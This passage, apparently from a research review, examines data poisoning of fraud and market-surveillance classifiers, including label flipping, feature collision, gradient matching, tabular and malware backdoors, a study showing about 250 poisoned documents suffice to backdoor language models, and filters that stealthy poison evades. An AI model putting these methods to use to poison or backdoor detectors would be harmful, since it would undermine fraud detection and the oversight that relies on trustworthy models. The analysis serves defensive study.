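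The consequences of getting caught also differ. When the bank blocked one victim's account, the fraudster still had up to 29 others and remained anonymous. A manipulator's orders carry a customer code, so one alert may lead investigators to look through years of them. In both settings, though, successful poisoned examples can pay for themselves, because each missed fraud earns the fraudster money and each missed layering episode may earn the trader a profit.

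Retraining is likely to be slower and more selective in market surveillance than in the simulated bank, which automatically added new transfers to its training data every week or two. A manual process like the one FINRA described in 2022 would break the feedback loop if it used only reviewed cases, but the loop would return if the team used unreviewed trading as examples of legitimate activity.

The age of the data also limits the comparison. The newest transfers date from February 2015, and customers' payment habits and banks' security checks have changed since then. The net effect on the results is unclear, because newer checks may stop frauds that succeeded in the simulation, while faster payments would give a bank less time to react.

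The neural network was also very small by current standards. It had 34 hand-made input features and roughly 2,200 adjustable weights, far fewer weights than a network that reads images or long sequences of order-book snapshots. Paladini and colleagues propose testing deep learning systems that find their own features. A larger network might learn subtler signs of fraud, or it might memorise a handful of wrongly labelled examples more easily. These results don't show which is more likely.

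A surveillance team could test this on its own archive without placing orders in the market. It would insert simulated layering into past order data, let the missed cases accumulate over several retraining rounds, and compare frozen and retrained models, each with altered and cleaned histories. If the frozen model missed nearly as much as the retrained one, the team should first protect the account histories that feed the model's features. If the retrained model missed far more, the team should first stop treating unreviewed trading as legitimate.

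## Wrong labels, targeted poison and hidden triggers in deep models

The fraudster in the Milan bank experiment chose transfers that would get past the current detector, without calculating how each one would change the next version. A more deliberate adversary would choose poisoned examples for their effect on the retrained model. This adversary could corrupt labels, craft correctly labelled examples that mislead the model about one planned case, or plant a backdoor. Some of these attacks work very well in published tests, but mostly when the adversary can set the labels, which an outside trader can't do.

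### Choosing poison by its effect on the trained model

Researchers describe the adversary's task as a two-level optimisation, in which one problem contains another:

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{F}} \; A\big(w^{*}(P)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad w^{*}(P) = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, T \cup P} \ell(w; x, y).$$

The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training. T is the clean training data and P is the set of poisoned examples. Each example has features x and a label y, and the loss ℓ measures how badly a model with weights w fits that example. The surveillance team, unaware of P, looks for the weights w*(P) that minimise the total loss on both sets. The adversary solves the outer problem, where A is what they want from the trained model and F is the set of examples they can supply. For an outside trader, F contains only valid orders, with whatever labels the analysts or the system give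 them.

To hide one planned episode of layering, the adversary could set A to the negative of the loss on that episode under the label "legitimate". In the earlier example, A is −2.41 when the model scores the episode at 0.91 and rises to −1.39 if poisoning lowers the score to 0.75. To cause false alarms, the adversary could set A to the average score of legitimate trading. The adversary can also restrict F to examples that look ordinary, much like the attack on regression models in the next section, which was designed to avoid filters.

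The problem is easy to solve for a detector that only averages its data, because a formula gives the new average. A deep network has no such formula, so the only exact way to find the effect of a set of poisoned examples is to train on it. An adversary with 100 poisoned examples of 20 features each would need 2,000 training runs to test a small change to each number. At an hour per run, this would take 83 days and show only the direction in which to make the first adjustment to the examples.

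Working backwards through training, as in the water-plant experiments, is faster, but it requires storing or reconstructing every training step, and a large network may take hundreds of thousands of steps. Poison tuned to one training run may also fail on another, because a network ends up with different final weights if it starts from different random weights or sees its examples in a different order.

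Most attacks therefore solve an easier problem. They might use a fixed surrogate model or account for only the next few training steps. Some change labels without optimisation.

### Wrong labels

Label flipping changes a training example's label, y, but not its input, x. An adversary who wants the model to miss misconduct relabels manipulative examples as legitimate. Suppose 40 training examples labelled manipulative closely resemble the layering the adversary plans, and the alert threshold is 0.80. Relabelling nine of them leaves 31, or 78 percent, labelled manipulative, so the model would learn a score just below the threshold. If the adversary instead flipped nine labels at random among 1,000 confirmed cases of all kinds, on average fewer than one of those 40 examples would be relabelled.

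Scattered label flips had little effect in a recent test on network intrusion detection. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, two networks that classify each query by comparing it with labelled rows supplied alongside it, without further training. The researchers supplied 2,000 rows of network traffic and relabelled some of the attacks as benign. With 10 percent poison, both models still classified more than 99 percent of clean test rows correctly. With 20 percent, TabPFN-2.5 stayed at 99 percent while TabICL fell to 88 percent. The poison was in the reference rows, not in training data, so the result is only indirect evidence about a retrained surveillance model.

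An attacker can do more damage by choosing which labels to flip. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2022 attack on price forecasting models in which Gallagher and colleagues calculated how profitable each training example would have been to trade on, then swapped the buy and sell labels on the least profitable ones. Flipping 10 percent of the labels increased trading losses by more than 130 percent. The attacker needed write access to the labels and a way to calculate each example's profit.

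The reverse attack labels legitimate trading as manipulative, so that the model raises more false alarms than analysts can review. In the earlier example, a model caught 95 of 100 manipulative sequences among ten million and raised about 10,000 false alerts. If poisoning raised the false alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, there would be about 50,000. The model would still flag the 95 real cases, but a team that can review 12,000 alerts would get through only 24 percent of the total and, if it picked them at random, would see about 23 of those cases.

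Such an attack might need few records, because the manipulative class is small. If an archive of millions of sequences held only 1,000 confirmed cases, adding 500 market-making sequences to them would make up a third of the class. But if alerts then rose fivefold, the team would notice within days and could go back to an older model. Zeng and colleagues warn that poisoning could overwhelm compliance teams with false positives, but cite no experiment that measured this.

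### The insurance-fraud test

The most striking figure for label flipping in finance comes from *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025). Kure, Sarkar and colleagues trained a random forest to detect fraud in insurance claims from a dataset of one million records, and report that recall fell from 88 to 47 percent after they flipped 5 percent of the labels. The reported setup doesn't explain so large a fall, and the paper's results contradict one another, but Zeng and colleagues cite it as confirmation that random flipping can cause severe errors in financial systems.

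It is not even clear which labels the researchers changed. One passage of the paper says they flipped 5 percent of "fraud and non-fraud labels", and another says 5 percent of fraud labels. Suppose a fraction q of some group of similar claims is fraudulent, and the model flags the group if more than half of its labels say fraud. Under the two readings, the fraction labelled fraud becomes

$$q_{\text{both}} = 0.95q + 0.05(1-q) = 0.05 + 0.9q, \qquad q_{\text{fraud only}} = 0.95q.$$

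Flipping both kinds of label moves the fraudulent share of claims in every group towards one half, but never across it, so a model with plenty of data should make the same decisions as before. Flipping only fraud labels changes the decision only for groups in which between 50 and 53 percent of the claims are fraudulent. It should also reduce false alarms, but the reported false positive rate rose from 0.5 to 2.8 percent. A real random forest is noisier than this idealised model, but averaging over many trees should reduce the effect of scattered errors.

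The reported measures also imply very different amounts of fraud in the test data. With fraud share π, recall R and false positive rate f,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)f}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \pi R + (1-\pi)(1-f).$$

Kure and colleagues give precision as 79 percent before poisoning and 38 percent after, and accuracy as 97.2 and 74.5 percent. Solving each equation for π gives:

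| Fraud share implied by | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, recall and false positive rate | 2% | 4% |
| Accuracy, recall and false positive rate | 20% | 45% |

All four numbers should be the same if the researchers tested both models on the same claims. At a fraud share of 3 percent, the poisoned model's accuracy would be about 96 percent, not 74.5 percent.

One possible cause is that the test labels were wrong too, since the paper describes poisoning the data before splitting it into training and test sets. If 3 percent of a million claims are fraudulent and someone flips 5 percent of all labels, 28,500 frauds remain labelled as fraud and 48,500 legitimate claims are mislabelled as fraud. A perfect detector would then appear to catch only 37 percent of the claims labelled as fraud. But its measured precision would be 95 percent, so wrong test labels do not explain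 the reported precision of 38 percent either. Until someone repeats the test, the fall from 88 to 47 percent is poor evidence of how much damage a 5 percent flip can do.

### Poison with correct labels

An adversary who can't change the labels in training data may still be able to alter the inputs. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks that do this while keeping the original labels. Two of the main designs, feature collision and gradient matching, mostly come from work on images, where an attacker can change thousands of pixels without a person noticing.

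Feature collision exploits the difference between what a reviewer looks at and what the network computes. Let φ(x) be the list of numbers that the network's inner layers produce from input x, just before the last layer turns them into a score. The adversary starts from an ordinary example b, has a planned manipulation t, and looks for a poisoned example p that resembles b to a person but t to the network:

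$$\min_{p}\; \lVert \varphi(p) - \varphi(t) \rVert^{2} + \beta \lVert p - b \rVert^{2}.$$

The constant β sets how much weight the adversary gives to keeping p close to b. Suppose a network reduces each order sequence to a single number, φ = c + 2s, where c is the share of volume cancelled and s is a timing detail that a reviewer would ignore. The layering case has c = 0.96 and s = 0.10, so φ = 1.16. An ordinary sequence with c = 0.40 and s = 0.10 has φ = 0.60. If the adversary raises its s to 0.38, φ becomes 1.16, the same as for layering. A reviewer sees that the customer cancelled only 40 percent of their volume and labels the sequence legitimate. Training on that label then lowers the score of every sequence with φ = 1.16, including the layering case.

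The collision depends on the network still computing φ in the same way after retraining. If retraining changes the formula to φ = c + s, the poisoned example moves to 0.78 and the layering case to 1.06. The attack is therefore more reliable when a team retrains only the last layer, as in some forms of transfer learning, than when it retrains the whole network.

Gradient matching looks at the training steps instead. A gradient lists how much, and in which direction, an example pulls on each weight. The adversary would like to train the model on the planned manipulation with the label "legitimate", but can't insert that record. So they choose correctly labelled examples whose combined gradient points the same way, by minimising

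$$1 - \frac{\langle g_{t},\, g_{P} \rangle}{\lVert g_{t} \rVert \, \lVert g_{P} \rVert},$$

where g_t is the gradient of the record they can't insert and g_P is the combined gradient of the poison. The expression is zero when the two point in exactly the same direction. In a model with two weights, suppose g_t is (6, 2). One poisoned example contributes (2, 1) and another (1, 0). Neither points in the right direction alone, but they add up to (3, 1), which does, at half the strength. Two of each would reproduce the forbidden record's pull.

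The calculation requires gradients from the model or a good surrogate. It also has to remain valid throughout training, because the gradients change whenever the weights do.

Nassiri and colleagues ran the closest available test of an adversary who can supply only genuine, correctly labelled records. They drew up to 20 percent of the 2,000 rows from real network traffic that lay unusually close to the opposite class, such as benign connections that resembled attacks. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 99.8 to 99.6 percent for TabPFN-2.5 and staying between 99 and 100 percent for XGBoost trained on the selected rows. Even on the hardest tenth of the test rows, accuracy did not decline steadily.

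This result is mildly reassuring, but the attack was weak. The researchers chose equal numbers of borderline rows from both classes, so the two sets would tend to pull the boundary in opposite directions. A manipulator would supply only borderline legitimate trading. The two classes were also easy to tell apart, and the test measured overall accuracy, which could stay high even if the model missed the one case an attacker had chosen. Nassiri and colleagues caution that other ways of selecting genuine rows might work better.

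### Backdoors

To plant a backdoor, the adversary ensures that the trigger always appears in the training data with the label they want, so the model learns to treat it as strong evidence for that label. After deployment, the adversary adds the trigger to inputs that the model would otherwise flag. Work on backdoors in neural networks largely builds on *BadNets*, a 2017 paper by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg.

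In the simple classifier from the first section, a score of 0.91 corresponds to a weighted sum of 2.31. Suppose poisoning teaches the model to give the trigger a weight of −4. A layering sequence that contains the trigger has a sum of −1.69 and a score of 0.16, far below the alert threshold. Without the trigger, the sequence still scores 0.91, so a test on ordinary data doesn't reveal the backdoor. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested backdoors on images of digits and clothing. They worked on 97 to 100 percent of triggered images and never lowered accuracy on normal images by more than 3.3 points, while label flipping visibly reduced it.

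The labels on poisoned examples matter a lot because an example's pull on the model is proportional to the gap between its score and its label. A layering sequence with the trigger and a false "legitimate" label has a score of 0.91 and a label of 0. An ordinary sequence with the trigger and a correct label might score 0.05, which gives it about one-eighteenth of the pull. The model already classifies it correctly, so training on it teaches the model little about the trigger. Clean-label backdoors therefore work better with legitimate examples that look suspicious. In malware detection, *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) tests this idea by adding triggers to harmless programs that resemble malware.

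In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) attacked models for tabular data, the kind of data that fraud detectors use. They trained a model, then optimised a trigger, a single set of changes that pushed many different records towards the chosen label without moving them far from common values. They added the trigger to some training records and set the labels themselves. Their "black-box" attacker didn't know the target model's design and prepared the trigger on a different network, but had the full training set. *RAMP* (2026) tests clean-label backdoors on MalConv and MalConvGCG, two networks that read the raw bytes of a program file.

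| System | Labels on poisoned examples | Poison share | Success with trigger | Accuracy on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL (Nassiri and colleagues) | Wrong | 0.5% | 96% and 99.7% | 99.8% or more, even at 20% poison |
| Census income records, four models (Tajalli and colleagues) | Wrong | 1% | 83–99% | 85–86%, about the same as without poison |
| Malware, MalConv (*RAMP*) | Correct | 1% | 73% | 98.8% |
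| Malware, MalConvGCG (*RAMP*) | Correct | 1% | 14% | 98.7% |
| Malware, MalConvGCG (*RAMP*) | Correct | 10% | 46% | 98.5% |

The intrusion result came from poisoning only ten of 2,000 rows, but the main trigger set several features to ten standard deviations above their average, which a basic check for extreme values would catch. The attack's zero success rate against XGBoost does not show that XGBoost resists backdoors, because the researchers trained it on clean data as a control. In *CatBack*, a version of XGBoost trained on poisoned census records misclassified about 99 percent of records containing the trigger.

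*CatBack* also includes card payments, of which about 0.2 percent are fraudulent. With "legitimate" as the target label, the trigger succeeded on about 99.9 percent of the payments that contained it. This is weak evidence that the trigger hides fraud if those payments included ones that were already legitimate, because a model that ignored the trigger would then score about 99.8 percent. The results with "fraud" as the target label are more informative. With 1 percent of the training data poisoned, all four models labelled more than 99 percent of triggered payments as fraud, so an adversary who could add the trigger to customers' payments could cause false alarms on demand. However, the falsely labelled payments would then outnumber the real frauds about five to one, and anyone who counted the frauds in the training data would notice.

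Clean-label results vary much more. In *RAMP*, the 73 percent success rate against MalConv varied by about 19 points between training runs and did not rise with more poison. Adding only the trigger to harmless files, without *RAMP*'s other changes, gave a success rate of about 5 percent. On images, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports two clean-label attacks with success rates of 48 and 2 percent when the attacker poisoned a tenth of the target class. On text, *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) found nearly 100 percent success with 1 to 2 percent poison on film reviews, but only 60 percent with 10 percent poison on a hate speech dataset.

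Order books are time series, which are also vulnerable to backdoors. According to *TimeGuard* (2026), research on backdoors in time-series classifiers has mostly used physiological and activity signals, and the first attack on forecasting models was *BackTime* (2024), which chose its triggers by two-level optimisation. *BadTime* (2025) made long-range forecasts follow a planned pattern by poisoning 1 percent of the training samples, and two anomaly detectors did no better than chance at finding the trigger. The attack worked best when it spread the trigger over two related variables. These attackers could edit the recorded series directly, whereas a trader would have to create the trigger by placing orders in a live market.

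### Whether the count or the share matters

To poison 1 percent of an archive of ten million order sequences, an attacker would need 100,000 poisoned examples. If a fixed number were enough regardless of the archive's size, a large archive would offer much less protection. A fixed number appears to be enough to plant backdoors in large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text, or token.

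Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successful backdoor made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up only 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest's.

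The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch from English to German after between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Souly and colleagues fitted this curve to the success rate, with n examples in total and k of them poisoned:

$$\text{success} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}.$$

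By this formula, 80 percent success takes about 32 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 37 when n is 100,000. These counts are lower than the 50 to 90 that the researchers report for the experiment, so the formula isn't a reliable guide to the number needed. In both the formula and the experiment, however, the size of the dataset has little effect on that number.

The figure of 250 does not apply to every attack. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls in a language model with about four billion weights. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when those examples made up 49 percent of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number needed also depends on training settings. In one test by Souly and colleagues, lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each training step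 moves the weights, raised it from 20 to 90.

The count matters because poisoned examples compete mainly with the clean examples that resemble them. If a trigger phrase appears nowhere else, the adversary supplies every example containing it, however large the dataset is. No clean data contradict the poison, so the adversary needs only enough examples for the model to learn the rule. Without a trigger, an adversary who wants the model to miss ordinary layering has to compete with the confirmed cases. If similar sequences carry 100 correct labels, adding 250 false ones would lower the learned score to about 0.29, but with 1,000 correct labels the score would fall only to 0.80. The total size of the archive may therefore offer little protection, while the number of confirmed cases of each type of manipulation could matter a great deal.

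A surveillance model might need more than 250 poisoned examples for several reasons. The language-model attacker wrote both the trigger and the response, which is equivalent to setting the label. Each document also contained 400 to 900 random tokens, and the model learned from every one, so 250 documents provided at least 100,000 training targets. An order sequence usually has one label and provides one target. Surveillance models are also likely to be much smaller, and nobody has shown that the result holds for small classifiers trained on numbers.

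Other findings suggest that fewer poisoned examples could be enough. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single example can plant a backdoor in a linear classifier if the attacker chooses the example's label and can make its features strong enough. An exchange's limits on order size and price would restrict how extreme such an example could be. Class imbalance may also help the attacker. *RPP* (2026) reports more than 95 percent success at a poisoning rate of 0.3 percent in extremely imbalanced datasets, though not in market surveillance.

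Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. In one fine-tuning test, 100,000 clean examples reduced its success to nearly zero. This might help a surveillance team that updates an existing model, but it would not help one that retrains from scratch on its whole archive, because the training data would include the poisoned examples each time.

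### An adversary who can only send orders

Outside traders can't flip labels themselves, so to get their manipulation mislabeled they have to deceive an analyst or avoid raising an alert. The second method works only if the model already misses some of their manipulation. Causing a flood of false alarms is even less practical, because analysts would have to confirm the trader's own orders as manipulative, which invites prosecution, or believe false complaints about other people's trading.

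The same restriction rules out most of the strongest backdoor results. To produce a wrongly labelled example with a trigger, the trader would have to carry out real manipulation that includes the trigger and goes undetected. This could be worthwhile if small episodes escape notice and the trader wants to hide larger ones later, but each poisoned example would be an offence recorded under the trader's customer code.

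Feature collision and gradient matching don't require false labels, but they need a good copy of the network and precise control over its inputs. In the collision example, the adversary had to raise s to exactly 0.38. A trader can set the timing and size of their own orders, but the measured imbalance of the book also depends on other traders' orders. Without the model's scores, the trader couldn't check whether the collision had worked.

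Clean-label backdoors are therefore the most plausible attack for an outsider. The trader would place genuine but misleading orders, as described earlier, with an unusual pattern in them, and then repeat that pattern during real manipulation. The malware results are the closest comparison, because there too the attacker can leave the labels alone and the defender has to keep retraining on new samples. But malware authors can often add filler to a file without changing what the program does, while every order placed in a market can be executed.

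The trigger also has to remain detectable after orders are converted into features. Suppose the trader always uses orders of 137 shares. If a model receives only the imbalance of the book and the share of volume cancelled, the order size is not in its input. If it receives the total volume at each price, its input is 1,137 shares when other people's orders at that price add up to 1,000, and a different total a moment later. A useful trigger would have to be a pattern that the features preserve and other traders don't disturb, which is hard to choose without knowing the features.

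The number of examples needed depends on the model's scope. If the trader must poison 1 percent of the training data, that means 50 sequences for a model trained on 5,000 from one thinly traded stock, and 100,000 for a model trained on a market-wide archive of ten million. The second figure could be much lower if the attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned sequences than on their share of the data.

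Using the backdoor is also risky, because each manipulation has to include the trigger. Once investigators recognise the trigger in one case, they can search the audit trail for every other order sequence that contains it.

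## Filtering suspicious examples out of the training data

When a trader poisons a surveillance model with genuine orders, the provenance records look fine, so the surveillance team has to examine the orders themselves. It can use a filter, a program that scores each training example for signs of poison and removes the most suspicious ones. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes the usual procedure. The team fits the filter to all its data, including any poison, and sets a threshold that removes a chosen share, such as 5 percent of each class. It then trains the model on the rest.

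A filter works only if poisoned examples differ from clean ones in the way the filter's designers assumed. Filtering is harder in surveillance because real manipulation is also rare and unusual, so a filter that removes unusual records may remove the examples most useful for training the model.

### Distance from trusted examples

If the team has a trusted set, a small set of training data checked by hand and assumed free of poison, it can measure how far each new example is from the nearest trusted examples with the same label. Suppose traders cancelled 30 to 50 percent of the volume in the trusted legitimate sequences, and the filter allows a gap of 20 percentage points. A sequence labelled legitimate with 96 percent cancelled is 46 points from the nearest trusted one, so the filter removes it.

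This filter assumes that poison lies far from honest examples with the same label, and that the trusted set covers every kind of honest trading. If the trusted set contains no market makers, the filter will remove market makers who cancel 95 percent of their orders. Koh and colleagues consider it an open question whether a small trusted set can stop an attacker without rejecting honest data that resembles nothing in the set. A team that could check a large set by hand could train on that set alone. Clean-label poison might also get into the trusted set, because by definition a reviewer would accept its labels.

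### Disagreement with neighbours' labels

Another filter compares each training example's label with the labels of the most similar examples, and removes the example if most of those labels differ from its own. In the label-flipping case from the previous section, 40 examples resembled the planned layering, and the adversary relabelled nine of them as legitimate. If the filter compares each of the nine with ten of the other 39, about eight of the ten will be labelled manipulative, so the filter will remove all nine.

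The method assumes that poisoned examples are a minority among their neighbours. If the adversary relabels 25 of the 40 manipulative examples as legitimate, a correctly labelled one will have only three or four neighbours out of ten labelled manipulative, and the filter will remove the correct examples instead. The filter can also remove correct examples when there is no attack. When investigators confirm the first three cases of a new kind of manipulation, most of their neighbours are likely to be sequences that the system labelled legitimate and nobody examined.

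The filter is also less reliable where honest and manipulative trading overlap. It may remove a market maker's sequence if several of the sequence's neighbours are confirmed layering cases.

### Patterns in a network's internal features

Filters designed for backdoors often examine what the network computes from each example, rather than the example itself. The team trains a network on the suspect data and records the output of one of its inner layers, φ(x), for every example with a given label. A clustering test splits these outputs into two groups and treats an unusually small, separate group as possible poison. A spectral test finds the direction v in which the outputs vary most, and scores each example by how far it lies from the average μ in that direction:

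$$s(x) = \big(v \cdot (\varphi(x) - \mu)\big)^{2}.$$

Suppose 1,000 examples are labeled "legitimate" and 50 of them contain a trigger. In one direction, the triggered examples average 6, while the other 950 average 0 with a variance of 1. The triggered examples raise the overall variance in that direction to 2.7. If no other direction varies as much, the test selects this one, and a typical triggered example scores about 32, while the others average about 1.

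Both tests assume that the network represents the trigger strongly and that the poisoned examples resemble one another inside the network. The spectral test also works only if the poison causes more variation than any difference among honest traders. With five triggered examples instead of 50, the variance would be only 1.2. The difference between market makers and pension funds could easily exceed that, and the test would then remove the most extreme honest traders. Feature collision, described in the previous section, avoids both tests more directly, because the adversary chooses poison with the same internal features as the planned manipulation.

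### Rejecting examples that worsen the results

In reject on negative impact (RONI), as Koh and colleagues describe it, the team trains one model on trusted data and another on the same data plus one candidate example. It rejects the candidate if the two models differ significantly. A post on the technology publisher O'Reilly's site describes a simpler version, which removes rows that reduce prediction accuracy. To measure accuracy fairly, the team needs to hold out cases from training.

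This method works only if a poisoned example does measurable harm by itself and the held-out cases reveal it. Suppose a single example lowers the score of the planned layering from 0.91 to 0.909. Nobody would reject it for that, but if the effects added up, 111 such examples would bring the score below the 0.80 threshold. If the held-out cases include nothing like the planned layering, the team won't see even the combined effect.

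Testing each example by retraining without it is impractical for a deep network. At an hour per training run, ten million candidates would take more than 1,100 years. Leaving out one customer's records at a time, for only the 50 customers who supply the most data, would take 50 hours. This would also detect poisoned examples that are harmful only in combination, provided they all carry the same customer code.

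### Poison that looks typical

Koh and colleagues showed in 2018 that poisoned examples don't have to look unusual. Earlier attacks were mostly designed without considering filters, and the ones the team tested failed to get past them. The team designed three new attacks to get past five filters.

| Filter | What it removes | How the poison passes |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | Examples far from the average of their class | The attacker considers only points inside the accepted region |
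| Slab | Examples far from their class average along the line joining the two averages | The same |
| Loss | Examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly | The attacker chooses poison that the poisoned model will fit well |
| Singular value decomposition | Examples outside the few directions that explain most of the data | Tight groups of poison help to determine those directions |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Poisoned examples in a tight group are one another's neighbours |

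Grouping the poisoned points did not make them less effective. The researchers proved that for two common linear classifiers, the attacker needs only two distinct poisoned points, one per class, each repeated as often as necessary. The proof assumes that the filter's accepted region is fixed and convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). A team could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker could get around this by adding a little random noise to each copy.

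To pass the loss filter, the attacker first looks for a "decoy" model that makes many errors on new cases but fits the clean training data fairly well. The attacker then chooses poisoned examples that the decoy also fits. Training on the poisoned data produces a model close to the decoy, so the poisoned examples have a low loss and the filter keeps them.

The attackers added poison equal to 3 percent of the clean data, and each filter removed 5 percent of each class, so it could have removed all the poison. On the Enron emails, the share of messages that a spam classifier got wrong rose from 3 to 24 percent, whichever filter was used. On film reviews, the error rose from 12 to 29 percent. Two image tasks were harder to attack. The error rose from 1 to 8 percent on pictures of dogs and fish, and hardly rose on handwritten ones and sevens. An attack that passes filters can also take little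 computation. The fastest reached 17 percent error on the emails in 27 seconds on two processor cores.

These attackers were much more powerful than an outside trader. They knew the clean training data, the test cases and the training method, and they chose the labels. When the defender trained a slightly different model from the one the attackers expected, the loss filter significantly reduced the damage. The models were also linear, and the attacks aimed to increase general error rather than hide one trader's manipulation. But if a filter stopped an attack that wasn't designed to evade filters, a bank can't assume it will stop one that is. The two filters in the Milan bank experiment also failed because the poison looked typical.

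### Trading damage for stealth

An attacker who doesn't know which filter the defender uses can still make the poison less conspicuous. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied this in models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. Their attacker chooses a set of poisoned points P to maximise

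$$\alpha\,L(P) - (1-\alpha)\,R(P),$$

where L is the error of the model trained with the poison, R is the risk of detection, and α sets the balance. At α = 1 the attacker ignores detection, and at 0.1 stealth matters most. The researchers rescaled the two terms, because otherwise one could swamp the other.

For a single poisoned point, the risk is proportional to

$$(e-\sigma)^2(e+\sigma)^2,$$

where e is the gap between the point's value and the clean model's prediction, and σ is the typical size of such gaps in honest data. The risk is zero when e equals σ or −σ. If the clean model predicts a rate of 12 percent for a loan and is typically wrong by 2 points, the attacker favours poisoned rates of 10 or 14 percent. Such a record looks like an ordinary error but still pulls the model in the attacker's direction.

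Filters can also do harm by discarding honest data. If honest errors follow a normal distribution, about 32 percent of honest records lie more than one standard deviation (σ) from the prediction. A filter that removes the largest errors first would discard nearly a third of the honest data before it reached poisoned records with errors of one σ.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the attack on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use. They did not adapt it to any particular defence. One of the defences, SEVER, applies a spectral test to each example's gradient, which describes how the example would change the model's weights. Another trims the examples with the largest losses, which the next section covers. Against the stealthiest attacks, most defences left the model with larger errors than no defence. These attacks did less damage to an undefended model,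 so the attacker had to compensate with more poison. In some tests, more than 20 or 30 percent of the training data was poisoned. An outside trader could supply that much only in a narrow market or for an account's own baseline.

The researchers' own defence, BayesClean, uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a range of uncertainty as well as a value. The variance of a prediction for input x is

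$$\sigma_x^2 = \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 + x^{\top}\Sigma\,x.$$

The first term is the noise in the data, and the second reflects uncertainty about the model's weights, whose covariance is Σ. BayesClean keeps records close to the prediction, flags those somewhat farther away for inspection, and rejects the rest. For example, with hypothetical limits of two and three standard deviations, a predicted rate of 12 percent and a σ of 2 percentage points, it would keep rates from 8 to 16 percent, flag those from 6 to 8 or 16 to 18 percent, and reject anything outside those ranges.

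BayesClean doesn't need a trusted set or an estimate of how much poison there is. In the linear tests, it was competitive with other defences when there was little poison, and better than most when the poisoning rate exceeded about 20 to 30 percent. Its advantage may come partly from discarding fewer honest records, because poison that conflicts with the clean data tends to increase the estimated noise, which widens the accepted range. Results on deep networks were weaker, and in some settings the defence made predictions worse. BayesClean assumes that the model predicts a number. A team could use it for a model that forecasts an account's normal order size, but would have to redesign it for a classifier that separates manipulative from legitimate trading.

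### A proof that effective poison is detectable

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) prove that an attack that changes a model's behaviour strongly enough also leaves a detectable difference between clean and poisoned data. Their method, the Conformal Separability Test, needs a dataset known to be clean as well as the suspect one.

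For each dataset, the test asks how well a case x would fit with each possible label y. The answer is a p-value, the fraction of examples that look at least as strange as x would with that label. Labels with a p-value above a threshold ε are plausible. If no label is plausible under both datasets, the test flags the case:

$$\max_{y}\;\min\big(p_{\text{clean}}(x,y),\;p_{\text{suspect}}(x,y)\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

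Take a layering sequence that contains a backdoor's trigger, with ε = 0.05 and invented p-values:

| Label | Clean data | Suspect data | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Legitimate | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.01 |

The larger number in the last column is 0.02, so the test flags the sequence. If the two datasets were independent and both clean, the probability of such a disagreement would be at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75 percent.

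The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The team has data that it knows to be clean, in which the order of the records carries no information.
- There is a limited set of labels. The proof excludes models that predict numbers and datasets that are time series.
- The attacker alters existing records with a trigger. Attacks that add records fall outside the definition, although the researchers think the test may still detect them.
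- The attack is "effective" in a specific sense. At the chosen threshold, the attacker's label must be implausible under the clean data and the only plausible one under the suspect data.

The result depends heavily on the last condition, because that condition is nearly the same as what the test checks. Suppose weaker poison gives the layering sequence p-values of 0.20 for "manipulative" and 0.30 for "legitimate" under the suspect data. The attacker's label, "legitimate", is now more plausible, but with ε = 0.05 the test doesn't flag the sequence, because "manipulative" is still plausible under both datasets. Raising ε to 0.20 would flag it, but would also raise the bound on chance disagreements to 36 percent.

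Surveillance data do not meet several of these conditions. Nobody certifies a trading archive as clean, trading changes over time, and an outside trader adds records rather than altering them. A trader also only needs to push a score below the alert threshold, which may take much weaker poison than the definition requires.

Esfandiari and colleagues tested the method on images, with a small patch as the trigger. They first poisoned 1 percent of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The method missed between 1.2 and 1.4 percent of the held-out images with the patch and wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of clean ones. When they poisoned only 0.002 percent, the backdoor still worked on 69 percent of images with the patch, but the method missed about 48 percent of them. An attack can therefore be strong enough to be useful to an attacker but too weak to detect reliably.

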